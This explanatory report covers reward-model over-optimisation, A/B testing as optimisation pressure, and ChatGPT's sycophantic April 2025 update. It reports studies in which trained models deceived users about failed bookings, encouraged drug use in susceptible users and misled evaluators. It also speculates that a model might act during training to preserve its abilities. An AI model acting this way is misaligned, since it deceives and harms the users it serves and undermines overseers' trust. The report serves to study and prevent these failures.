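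Developers often try to restrain training with a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the model's divergence from its starting point from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the proxy score at any given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The model followed the same curve of gold score against divergence but stopped moving along it sooner, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

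According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted the penalty automatically to hold the divergence near a chosen value. Developers now tend to use a small fixed penalty. Many recipes for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers have no penalty.

Fresh labels are another safeguard. A developer can stop from time to time, collect comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new proxy. If a run of total length d consists of k equal stages, and each stage follows the training curve from its own starting point, the gold score at the end is

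k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The new proxies therefore add βd ln k, or about 1.4βd with four stages. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Fresh labels leave α unchanged, so they do not repair the losses from ordinary noise in the scores.

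The team list several limits of the experiment. It covered one kind of task, although they saw similar curves with WebGPT, and it compared only two sizes of answering model. They mostly used default PPO settings. The gold model and the proxies were also similar kinds of model, so they may share more errors with each other than the proxies share with people, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

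### What later experiments changed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and reproduced its main pattern. They also gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label to make the experiment more realistic, since human labellers often disagree. To reduce overoptimisation, they trained five proxies on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and combined their scores. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the five. Uncertainty weighting takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among them.

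For search, both cautious methods removed over-optimisation entirely, up to 12,500 drafts. Simply averaging the five scores was not enough when the labels were noisy. For training with PPO, the cautious methods reduced the decline on their own, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, and quality suffered considerably. This would be expected if the penalty only limits how far training moves the model, while the ensemble improves the score the model is trained on.

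The ensemble probably protects search better than it protects training because search applies less optimisation pressure. Five proxies trained on the same data are likely to share some errors. An answer that all five score too highly may be too rare to appear among 12,500 drafts, but training can move towards it gradually over thousands of steps.

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), have no separate reward model. DPO takes pairs of existing answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of constraint on divergence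 from the starting model. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. When the constraint was loose, quality often peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data. The smallest model's quality began to fall almost at once, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model and without the model generating new answers during training. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness of DPO, didn't prevent it. A developer couldn't have spotted the problem from the usual training statistics, because a model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was only weakly related to the quality of its own summaries.

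Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's training formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of Gao's search formula, fitted about equally well. So the rise and fall is better established than the difference in shape between training and search.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply the formula that Gao and colleagues lacked for the effect of the amount of data. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that any method that moves K nats from a starting model whose choice of answers does not depend on quality can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). So 2 nats can improve quality by at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats by at most four. This explains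 why the gains in Gao's experiment at first grew in proportion to d. The amount of data sets a second limit on the gain, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The lower of the two ceilings applies, so moving further helps only as long as the data can support it. Because the second ceiling contains a logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more nats.

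To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score reached by search closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted poorly (0.571). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies and clean labels, their tests favoured the square root of the logarithm. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

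They also tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they took 8,192 answers from the original model and weighted them as soft best-of-n does, for various values of λ. This approximates the distribution that training with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly. The best gold score followed the same law as in search. Lin Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n gives essentially the distribution that RLHF would learn if one first transformed the reward without changing how it ranks the answers.

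In theory, training and search can end up in nearly the same place. Gao's trained models used far more KL than search did to reach the same proxy score, so they can't have been near this ideal. Most of those runs had no KL penalty, so nothing discouraged changes unrelated to the score. Aouad and colleagues did not train a model with reinforcement learning, so their result covers the goal of that training but not what gradient updates do on the way there.

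### Training on users' approval

The experiments so far measure average quality, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Such ratings are free, and they contributed to ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025.

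The team began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and wrote four kinds of scenario:

- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and may approve of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rates the assistant after acting on its advice.
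- In political conversations, the user's question reveals an opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini then played the users and produced the feedback. In each round, the assistant held conversations, and an algorithm called KTO trained it towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones. KTO uses ratings of single answers, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

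Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The models encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks of harmful choices. In the booking scenarios, they claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The original model had shown almost none of this behaviour, except in some advice scenarios. The algorithm could build only on random variation in the model's answers.

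Williams and colleagues first had every simulated user reward harmful answers. In the therapy scenarios, they then reduced the share of such users to 2% and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while treating the others appropriately. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer stated these traits explicitly.

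An average KL divergence could easily miss such a change. If training moves the answers to 2% of users by 20 nats and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 0.4 nats, which is less than the divergence from picking the best of four drafts for every user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's.

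The safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, which often helped. But in the booking scenarios, the model stopped lying about its success and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter did not catch.

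When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was openly willing to deceive users for their own supposed benefit. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that developers can't rely on a model's stated reasons to reveal what training has taught it.

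The result doesn't seem peculiar to one model or algorithm. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and in early tests with a different training method. The study's main weakness is that all the users were simulated, and the team designed them to approve of harmful answers. The team also concede that the advice scenarios are unrealistic. The study doesn't establish how many real users would reward such answers, but it does show that a small number can be enough to produce the behaviour if the model can recognise those users. A concurrent study by Wen and colleagues did use human evaluators, and found that RLHF taught models to mislead them about whether answers were correct.

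Search could also treat susceptible users differently if it scored drafts by each user's predicted approval. For a susceptible user, it would pick a harmful draft whenever one appeared. But if the original model encourages a harmful plan once in 10,000 answers, the best of 16 drafts does so at most 16 times in 10,000. Training removes this limit because it makes harmful drafts more common.

### Is search safer at equal KL?

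In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, the safety researcher Buck (2022) wrote that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting a model or filtering its answers. Commenters on the post discussed whether it matters if a developer uses reinforcement learning or search when both move the answers equally far.

The commenter davidad objected that human feedback has systematic faults. For example, people may prefer an impressive made-up answer over "I don't know". But in ordinary text, arguments that look well reasoned are somewhat more likely to be sound, and a model that has learned from such text partly preserves this link. Choosing the model's most impressive answer therefore tends to select a sounder one. Training might break the link by teaching the model to look impressive without being sound.

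Another commenter, Erik Jenner, applied this to the case where training and search have equal KL. He argued that 30 nats of RLHF could plausibly give worse results than search with e³⁰ drafts, because training might find a different way to get the same score. His illustration uses two correlated quantities, which we can take to be an answer's score and its true quality. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected score of 3.24 and an expected quality of 1.62. But training could raise the average score to 3.24 and leave average quality at 0.

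The two cases differ in KL divergence, though. For normal distributions, raising the score by 3.24 takes 7.0 nats if quality stays the same, but 5.25 nats if quality also rises by 1.62. A training method that kept the divergence as low as possible for a given score would therefore preserve the link between score and quality. Jenner's worry applies to methods that don't minimise the divergence, and training in Gao's experiment used much more KL than it needed to.

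Buck replied to davidad that, in the ideal case, training with a KL penalty should end with the original distribution reweighted towards answers that score well. He saw no reason why this should break useful correlations more than best-of-n does. Which method does worse at a given score would depend on how score and true quality vary together. Jenner had at first agreed with davidad that RLHF was worse than filtering. This result made him much less sure, but he still went on to make his argument about 30 nats. Buck was not fully satisfied with his own argument, because it relied on the penalty.

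Sam Marks offered a model in which training does fail. One of its three components makes answers both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. The proxy measures persuasiveness. Filtering picks answers that are persuasive partly because they are true, so truth rises as well. Training instead adjusts how much each component contributes. If the third component is the most persuasive on average, training gives it all the weight and truth falls to zero. Paul Christiano replied that the difference depends on the example's assumption that the model can't strengthen one component without weakening another. Marks doubted that his example explained real over-optimisation, which also occurs in best-of-n.

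LawrenceC gave an example in which even ideal training is dangerous. A million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the reward model mistakenly gives one bad sentence 100,000. A filter that keeps a random sentence scoring above 99 takes 4.6 nats and returns the bad one about once in 10,000 times. To get the highest average score with the same 4.6 nats, ideal training would return the bad sentence about 38% of the time and otherwise choose almost evenly among the ordinary ones.

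The filter is safer here because it ignores the size of the reward model's error. Best-of-n is safer for the same reason, since it uses only the order of the scores, while training normally uses their size. This difference comes from how each method uses the reward model's scores, so a developer can give training much of the same protection by capping the scores or replacing each one with its rank among the original model's answers.

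LawrenceC pointed out that search with e³⁰ drafts isn't clearly safe either, and Rohin Shah expected search to suffer more than training from the extremal effect. Training can reach a high score by changing how the model produces answers, while search can reach it only by finding more extreme answers.

Buck cited Gao's finding that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under reinforcement learning and search, although he doubted that this settled much about more capable systems. In the same experiment, training even does better than search at equal KL divergence beyond the point where search peaks, since search over-optimises sooner. This happens because training achieves less per nat. However, davidad was concerned about the gap between what people approve of and what they would conclude after long deliberation, and Gao's gold model can't measure that gap.

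The examples from Marks and LawrenceC show that training can do worse than search at the same KL divergence, but not that it usually does. The dispute is still unresolved for real models trained with gradient updates.

Reinforcement learning and search seldom operate at equal KL. Reaching 30 nats by search would take about 30 trillion drafts for each question, whereas some of the training runs by Coste and colleagues went beyond 150 nats. Much of the safety of best-of-n comes from the fact that applying strong pressure with it would take too much compute.

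## How does product testing push on a model?

An A/B test compares only two versions of an assistant, but developers build the next version from the winner, so the effects of many tests accumulate, as the effects of many updates do in training.

### From random assignment to release

Suppose the developers of an assistant want to know whether it should end each answer by suggesting a follow-up question. Software randomly assigns some users to the new version (the treatment) and others to the current version (the control). As the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* explains, the product logs what users do, and the experimenters compute metrics for each group from the logs. Because users were assigned by chance, a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the change. But the metrics can reflect only what the logs contain, so they can show that a user came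 back but not whether she was glad she did.

Most changes make little difference, so tests need many users. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give the usual rule for the size of each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. A test of this size detects a true difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If 20% of users normally return after 30 days, σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Detecting a rise to 22% then takes 6,400 users in each group, and detecting a rise to 20.2% takes 640,000.

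When the test ends, someone decides whether to ship the change. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a common rule, which is to ship every change with a positive and statistically significant effect. Companies rely on such tests because their staff are bad at predicting the results. Slides by Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested did significant good, a third made no significant difference and a third did significant harm.

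### How many small decisions optimise a metric

Testing can optimise a metric even if nobody trains a model on it. A company might have 100 proposed changes whose effects on retention vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If it shipped them all, retention would on average stay the same. If it tested them accurately and shipped only those that raised retention, it would ship about 50, with an average effect of 0.08% each, and retention would rise by about 4%.

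Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results over a year and a half raised conversion, the share of visitors who go on to book, by 6% in total. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, so about 20 of the 250 produced the whole gain.

Selecting changes that raise retention also shifts any trait that tends to accompany higher retention. Suppose the 100 changes also make the assistant slightly more or less flattering, and their effects on flattery correlate at 0.3 with their effects on retention. If one unit is one standard deviation of the effects on flattery, the 50 changes that ship add about 12 units. Fifty changes picked at random would typically shift flattery by about 7 units, up or down. After 1,000 proposals, the selected changes have added 120 units, whereas random ones would typically have shifted flattery by only about 22, because their effects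 partly cancel. Flattery can increase this way even if nobody proposes or measures it.

Product testing works much like natural selection, with changes as mutations and retention as fitness. It also resembles a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which answers earn 1 or 0 and only those that earn 1 update the weights. But in reinforcement learning the scored answers also determine the direction of the update, whereas an A/B test only accepts or rejects a change that came from somewhere else. An A/B test therefore cannot select behaviour that no version shows.

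The changes a team proposes probably depend on earlier results. A team that sees follow-up questions raise retention has reason to propose more of them. Some statisticians now explicitly describe a programme of product tests as optimisation. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) treats a company's tests as a portfolio, where the goal is to get the largest cumulative gain from a limited number of users rather than to determine whether each test's effect is real.

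### Why retention becomes the metric

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call retention the overall metric that commercial companies will often aim to optimise. They define day-30 retention as the share of users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. A company can count return visits automatically. Retention is also more closely tied to revenue than helpfulness is, because a user who leaves for a competitor stops paying or seeing advertisements.

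Retention is slow to measure because the company has to wait the full 30 days and keep the same people on the same version throughout. Teams therefore often screen versions with a faster measure, such as conversation length. Conversation length then stands in for retention, which itself stands in for the helpfulness the developers wanted.

A more helpful assistant will often retain more users. But people may also return to an assistant that agrees with them, or that they have become attached to. An assistant can prolong a conversation by suggesting another question after it has fully answered the last one. It can guess when it should say "I don't know", because admitting ignorance might send the user to a competitor. It can recommend its own paid tier to someone who could get the same feature free elsewhere.

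Helpfulness can reduce retention. Someone who asks how to contest a parking fine and gets a complete answer has less reason to come back the next day. A language tutor that teaches less in each lesson can keep its pupils for longer.

### Will testing make assistants hold on to users?

The argument that A/B tests will push general assistants towards keeping users at the expense of helping them depends on four premises: developers use A/B tests to decide which updates to release; they judge the results by retention or something close to it; updates change more behaviour than developers intend; and it is easier to raise retention in ways that don't help users than by making the assistant more helpful.

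There is good evidence that developers use A/B tests in release decisions. OpenAI mentioned favourable A/B tests in its account of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. In September 2025 it bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and appointed Statsig's founder chief technology officer of its Applications division. The evidence for Google's Gemini is more circumstantial. Users report occasionally talking to an obviously different model, and Google is well known for testing nearly everything it makes.

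The role of retention is mostly inferred from commercial incentives. OpenAI has tracked hourly user retention to look for faults in Codex, its coding agent, but that is different from using retention to choose between versions. Developers also collect more direct judgements from users. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, often asks users to rate how well it is doing, and ChatGPT has asked for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and sometimes shows two answers to compare. A company could give these judgements more weight than retention.

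The premise about unintended changes is partly documented. Updates are frequent, with 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025 alone. Even one new line in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, affects how the model processes every question. Each test therefore compares two sets of behaviour, and the company accepts or rejects a set as a whole. It is less clear how much behaviour a typical update changes by accident.

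Most of the argument depends on an inference that unhelpful ways of raising retention are easier to find than helpful ones. The mechanisms are plausible, but the argument includes no data on how often proposed updates raise retention by helping users rather than by other means. If genuine improvements are common among the proposals, testing for retention will mostly select those.

The conclusion is about gradual drift, so it does not depend on testing having already changed assistants much. By one estimate, each decision supplies only one bit of optimisation. The pressure would increase if companies began to test many variants of models and prompts continuously, or to tailor assistants to individual users.

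Two other possible effects are more speculative. A model that learns not to recommend competitors might extend the habit to other situations, for example by choosing its maker's models when a user asks for software that needs a model. A model that has learned that it will be released only if it does well in A/B tests might also act during training to preserve abilities that help it retain users. One could check for drift towards retaining users by measuring how often successive releases prolong a conversation or discourage a user from leaving when this doesn't benefit the user.

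### Chai's chatbots

Two companies have published the metric they use for companion chatbots. Irvine and colleagues describe Chai Research's app, where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The stated aim was engagement. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been further trained on novels and other literature.

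Chai took its training labels from users' behaviour. The first version of the label counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it, and a later version required the user to send at least two more messages. The team trained a small reward model to predict this label and used the model for best-of-n sampling, usually with four drafts.

A/B tests then compared the chatbot with and without the reward model. The first test usually tracked conversation length for twelve hours. If a version beat the previous best, the team ran a 30-day test of retention on two groups of at least 10,000 new users each. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

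The 70% and the 30% do not describe the same version. In one 30-day test, Chai compared three reward models with the chatbot alone. They predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for another one, and whether both would happen. The changes relative to the chatbot alone were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Day-30 retention |
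|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. If Chai had screened these three by conversation length, as it normally did, it would have kept that version. Relying on a proxy can therefore lead a company away from even its own commercial goal.

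Users' explicit ratings were a weak guide to engagement. More than four in five ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict a four-star rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2% (±2.5 points). Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9% or 10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

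Irvine and colleagues also varied n, the number of drafts. Compared with four drafts, eight made conversations 6.9% longer and sixteen made them 13.6% longer, so each doubling added about the same amount. There was no sign of over-optimisation. But choosing among sixteen drafts applies little pressure, and conversation length is almost exactly what the reward model had learned to predict. The result therefore gives no reason to think that users' interests would have fared equally well.

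More drafts can also slow the replies. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3.0% shorter. A two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter, which would cancel most of the gain from eight drafts. The team settled on four drafts as a compromise between quality, cost and speed.

Chai thus applied one kind of selection inside another. For every message, the reward model chose among four drafts. Over a longer period, the team used A/B tests to compare reward models, training labels, amounts of conversation shown to the reward model, and numbers of drafts. In these tests, training the reward model on ten times as many examples added 11.4 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while making the model ten times as large added 5.0 points. The A/B tests therefore helped determine which replies the reward model would select, although they did not score individual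 replies.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger programme at Meta, where people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them. The team built 15 generations of the model behind these characters, starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. They developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

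Meta wanted to increase engagement, but nobody can calculate how a small change to one weight would alter the number of people who chat tomorrow, so the team used reward models as a substitute. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Meta then generated several replies to real users' messages, kept the highest-scoring ones as training examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on the same kind of score. It then ran an A/B test on every model update. One random group, usually with 10% of traffic, received the new version for seven days while an equally large group kept the old one.

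Meta reports two results from each test. Breadth is how often the average user engages during the week, counting only whether they engage in each period. Depth is the total amount of engagement per user among those who engage at all, in a unit the paper does not specify. Depth alone can mislead. If half the active users chat for 10 minutes and half for 30, the average is 20. If a new version then drives the first half away, depth rises by 50% although nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall in that case, so it makes sense to report both.

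Seven of the eight deployed versions had positive results, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The eleventh version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Each gain is relative to an earlier version, so the gains build on one another. Total engagement also rose over the period, though Nie and colleagues note that not all of this growth came from model updates.

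Meta also used A/B tests to choose how to train. Reinforcement learning on messages that users had sent to the latest model produced 10.6% more depth than training on messages sent to earlier models. Switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm increased breadth by 1.5%. Engagement was never a reward in training, but it still put pressure on the model by helping determine which data and algorithms the team used.

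### The version that failed

The twelfth version left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model's scores on users' conversations had not indicated a problem. It rated the new version's reply above the old one's 70.7% of the time, while the rate for successful versions had typically been between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testers, however, the rate was only 43.7%.

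Nie and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably, and the improvement was confined to conversations like those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues had produced the same over-optimisation in the laboratory, but here it occurred in a product used by millions. It occurred without an extreme score, since 70.7% is only slightly above the 67% of the time that the higher-scoring of two drafts outscores a fresh one.

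Afterwards, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated 65% as the limit. They also watched for a gap between results on internal and public conversations. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better. Nie and colleagues say this validates the approach, but one failure and three successes are weak evidence for any particular number. The gap between internal and public results may be the more useful warning, because it shows directly that the improvement does not generalise.

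Emojis had also become much more common in the eleventh and twelfth versions. The team corrected this after the twelfth version's poor result, but the eleventh had been one of the most successful, so engagement alone would not have exposed the problem. When the team removed all emojis from the text before scoring, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, so the reward model's scoring of emojis could not fully explain the increase. The team concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

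Meta's team also found that models trained to predict thumbs-up reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learns to favour flattery. They also often skip clarifying questions and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model learns to rate clarifying questions lower. Meta kept these predictions only as an additional score for selecting training examples, which reduces the pressure from them but does not eliminate it.

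Engagement served the same role in this programme as the gold score in Gao's experiment. The A/B test showed that the twelfth version scored well on the reward model without engaging people. A version that engaged people by making them dependent would have passed the same test, and Meta would have needed a measure that took priority over engagement to catch it.

### Instruction following and users' welfare

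Meta's characters also became better at following instructions. Nie and colleagues report a rise from 59.2% to 84.8%, although in the body of the paper they put the second version at about 75% on IFEval, the standard test they used. In a separate test, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. On a broader set of conversations it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

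Selection for engagement probably does not explain these gains. The team finished the seventh version, which scored 84.8%, before the eight large public tests. Nie and colleagues credit the gains to annotators, who marked replies that broke instructions and rewrote some of them. The seventh version still scores lower than the Llama model that Meta started from, which scores 87.5% on the same test. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the seventh version scores 50.5% and the Llama model 68.0%. These losses may matter little for a companion, but a general assistant that lost as much would be less helpful.

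Neither paper measured whether the chatbots were good for their users. Irvine and colleagues recorded conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention. Nie and colleagues also checked for unsafe replies, needless refusals, preachy language and several other faults, but these checks assessed the replies rather than their effects on users. Neither paper reports whether heavy users became more or less lonely, slept less, saw less of their friends or later thought the time well spent. At Meta, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which the paper counts as an improvement. Some of that rise could have come from the chatbot agreeing with users who were wrong.

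Average engagement can hide harm to a minority too. Suppose 100 active users each chat for 30 minutes a day. If two of them begin to chat for three hours, average engagement rises by 10%. It rises by the same amount if everyone chats for three minutes longer, but only the first case suggests that someone may have a problem.

### Winners look better than they are

A company that picks changes by their test results will on average overestimate their effects, because the best results are usually partly luck. The same winner's curse affects the top-scoring draft in best-of-n.

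As a rough example, suppose a company tests 250 proposals whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the tests' random errors have the same standard deviation. About 21 proposals will show a statistically significant gain. Their measured effects will average 0.26%, but their true effects will average 0.13%. The company would report a total gain of 5.4% and get 2.7%.

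*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper by Ryan Kessler, shows that adding up measured gains can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved. This can distort how a company divides its resources, because expanding the groups with the highest totals partly rewards luck.

The error is worst in small tests. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of elements on a website raised the click rate by 55%, based on a test of 919 visits. In a test that small, only a difference of about 50% or more would have been statistically significant, so any significant result was almost certain to be a large exaggeration. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each, they measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

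One remedy is to shrink each estimate towards zero. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a method that Meta uses. If x is the measured effect, σ its standard error and τ the typical variance of true effects in past experiments, the corrected estimate is

x · v/(v + σ²), with v = (x² + τ)/4.

When σ and τ both equal 1, a measured effect of 2 shrinks to 1.1, while one of 10 shrinks only to 9.6. A simpler method that shrinks all results by the same proportion would halve both.

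Mudd and colleagues checked this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. On average, their estimates were 21% closer to the repeated result than the original measurements were, and the simpler method's were 12% closer. The repeats contain random errors too, so even perfect estimates would not have matched them exactly.

Because of the winner's curse, testing usually raises a metric less than a company's records suggest. But a change that doesn't improve the metric can still win by luck, ship, and alter how the model behaves. Small, noisy tests therefore produce both weak optimisation and random drift.

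The figures from Chai and Meta are less vulnerable to this problem than those from the web experiments, because a new model or reward model can affect every reply and has much larger effects. Chai's 30.3% gain in retention had an uncertainty of 4.5 points, so luck can't explain most of it. Meta's "up to" figures of 8.8% and 19.4% are each the highest of eight measurements, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

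### A few changes bring most of the gain

A few changes often produce most of the gains from testing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early draft of a study published two years later, examined about 1,505 experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with an average of about 20 million users each. The tails of the true effects were so heavy that the best-fitting distribution had no finite variance. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article about the study, quotes its estimate that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains.

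In the 2019 overview by Azevedo and colleagues, a typical idea changes a key metric by only around 0.003%, while the standard error of a test with 20 million users is around 0.022%. A test of that size would get the sign of a typical effect right only about 55% of the time. Most individual decisions are therefore close to chance, and nearly all the optimisation comes from the few changes with large effects.

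If effects have thin tails, a company should run a few very large experiments, because it would rarely learn anything unexpected from a small one. If the tails are fat enough, it should run many small experiments, since even a small test can detect a huge effect and each additional idea might be the rare success. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the published version, calls this the "lean" strategy. For an assistant, it would mean trying more variants of the model, which also gives the company more candidates to select from.

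Fat tails also change which results to believe. In the 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues recommend shrinking barely significant results heavily and extreme results hardly at all. The 55% gain from rounded corners was large but only about twice its standard error, so it is still a result to distrust. An effect many times its standard error is probably real, unless the experiment is faulty. The Wikimedia Foundation once measured a 15% fall from a similar change of button shape and traced it to a bug in how the test had assigned users or recorded the data.

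The same analysis supports requiring stronger evidence when shipping a change has a cost. If shipping is free, the best policy for Bing is to ship any change whose gain is at least 0.47 standard errors, far below the usual standard of significance. If shipping has a cost equal to a 0.01% loss in the metric, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. Harm to users should also raise the threshold, but a company can account for that harm only if it measures it.

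Bing's most profitable change gave some ads longer titles. It raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and nobody had appreciated the idea's value before the test. Microsoft also tracked measures of users' experience, so it could check whether the change had made that experience worse, and the measures did not decline. If a new version of a companion chatbot raised retention by 12%, the metrics that Chai and Meta published would not distinguish a better companion from one that was harder to leave.

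## Was ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 a failure of training or of selection?

The update was a failure of both training and selection. Training produced a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, A/B tests favoured it, and OpenAI released it although some of its testers had doubts. If OpenAI had acted on those doubts, it would not have shipped this version, but users would still have had an earlier one that was also sycophantic.

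OpenAI gave its account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds an internal history based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

### From many versions to one

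For the April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes. They chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these with some users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

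OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April.

Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI lists more serious faults, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about a day.

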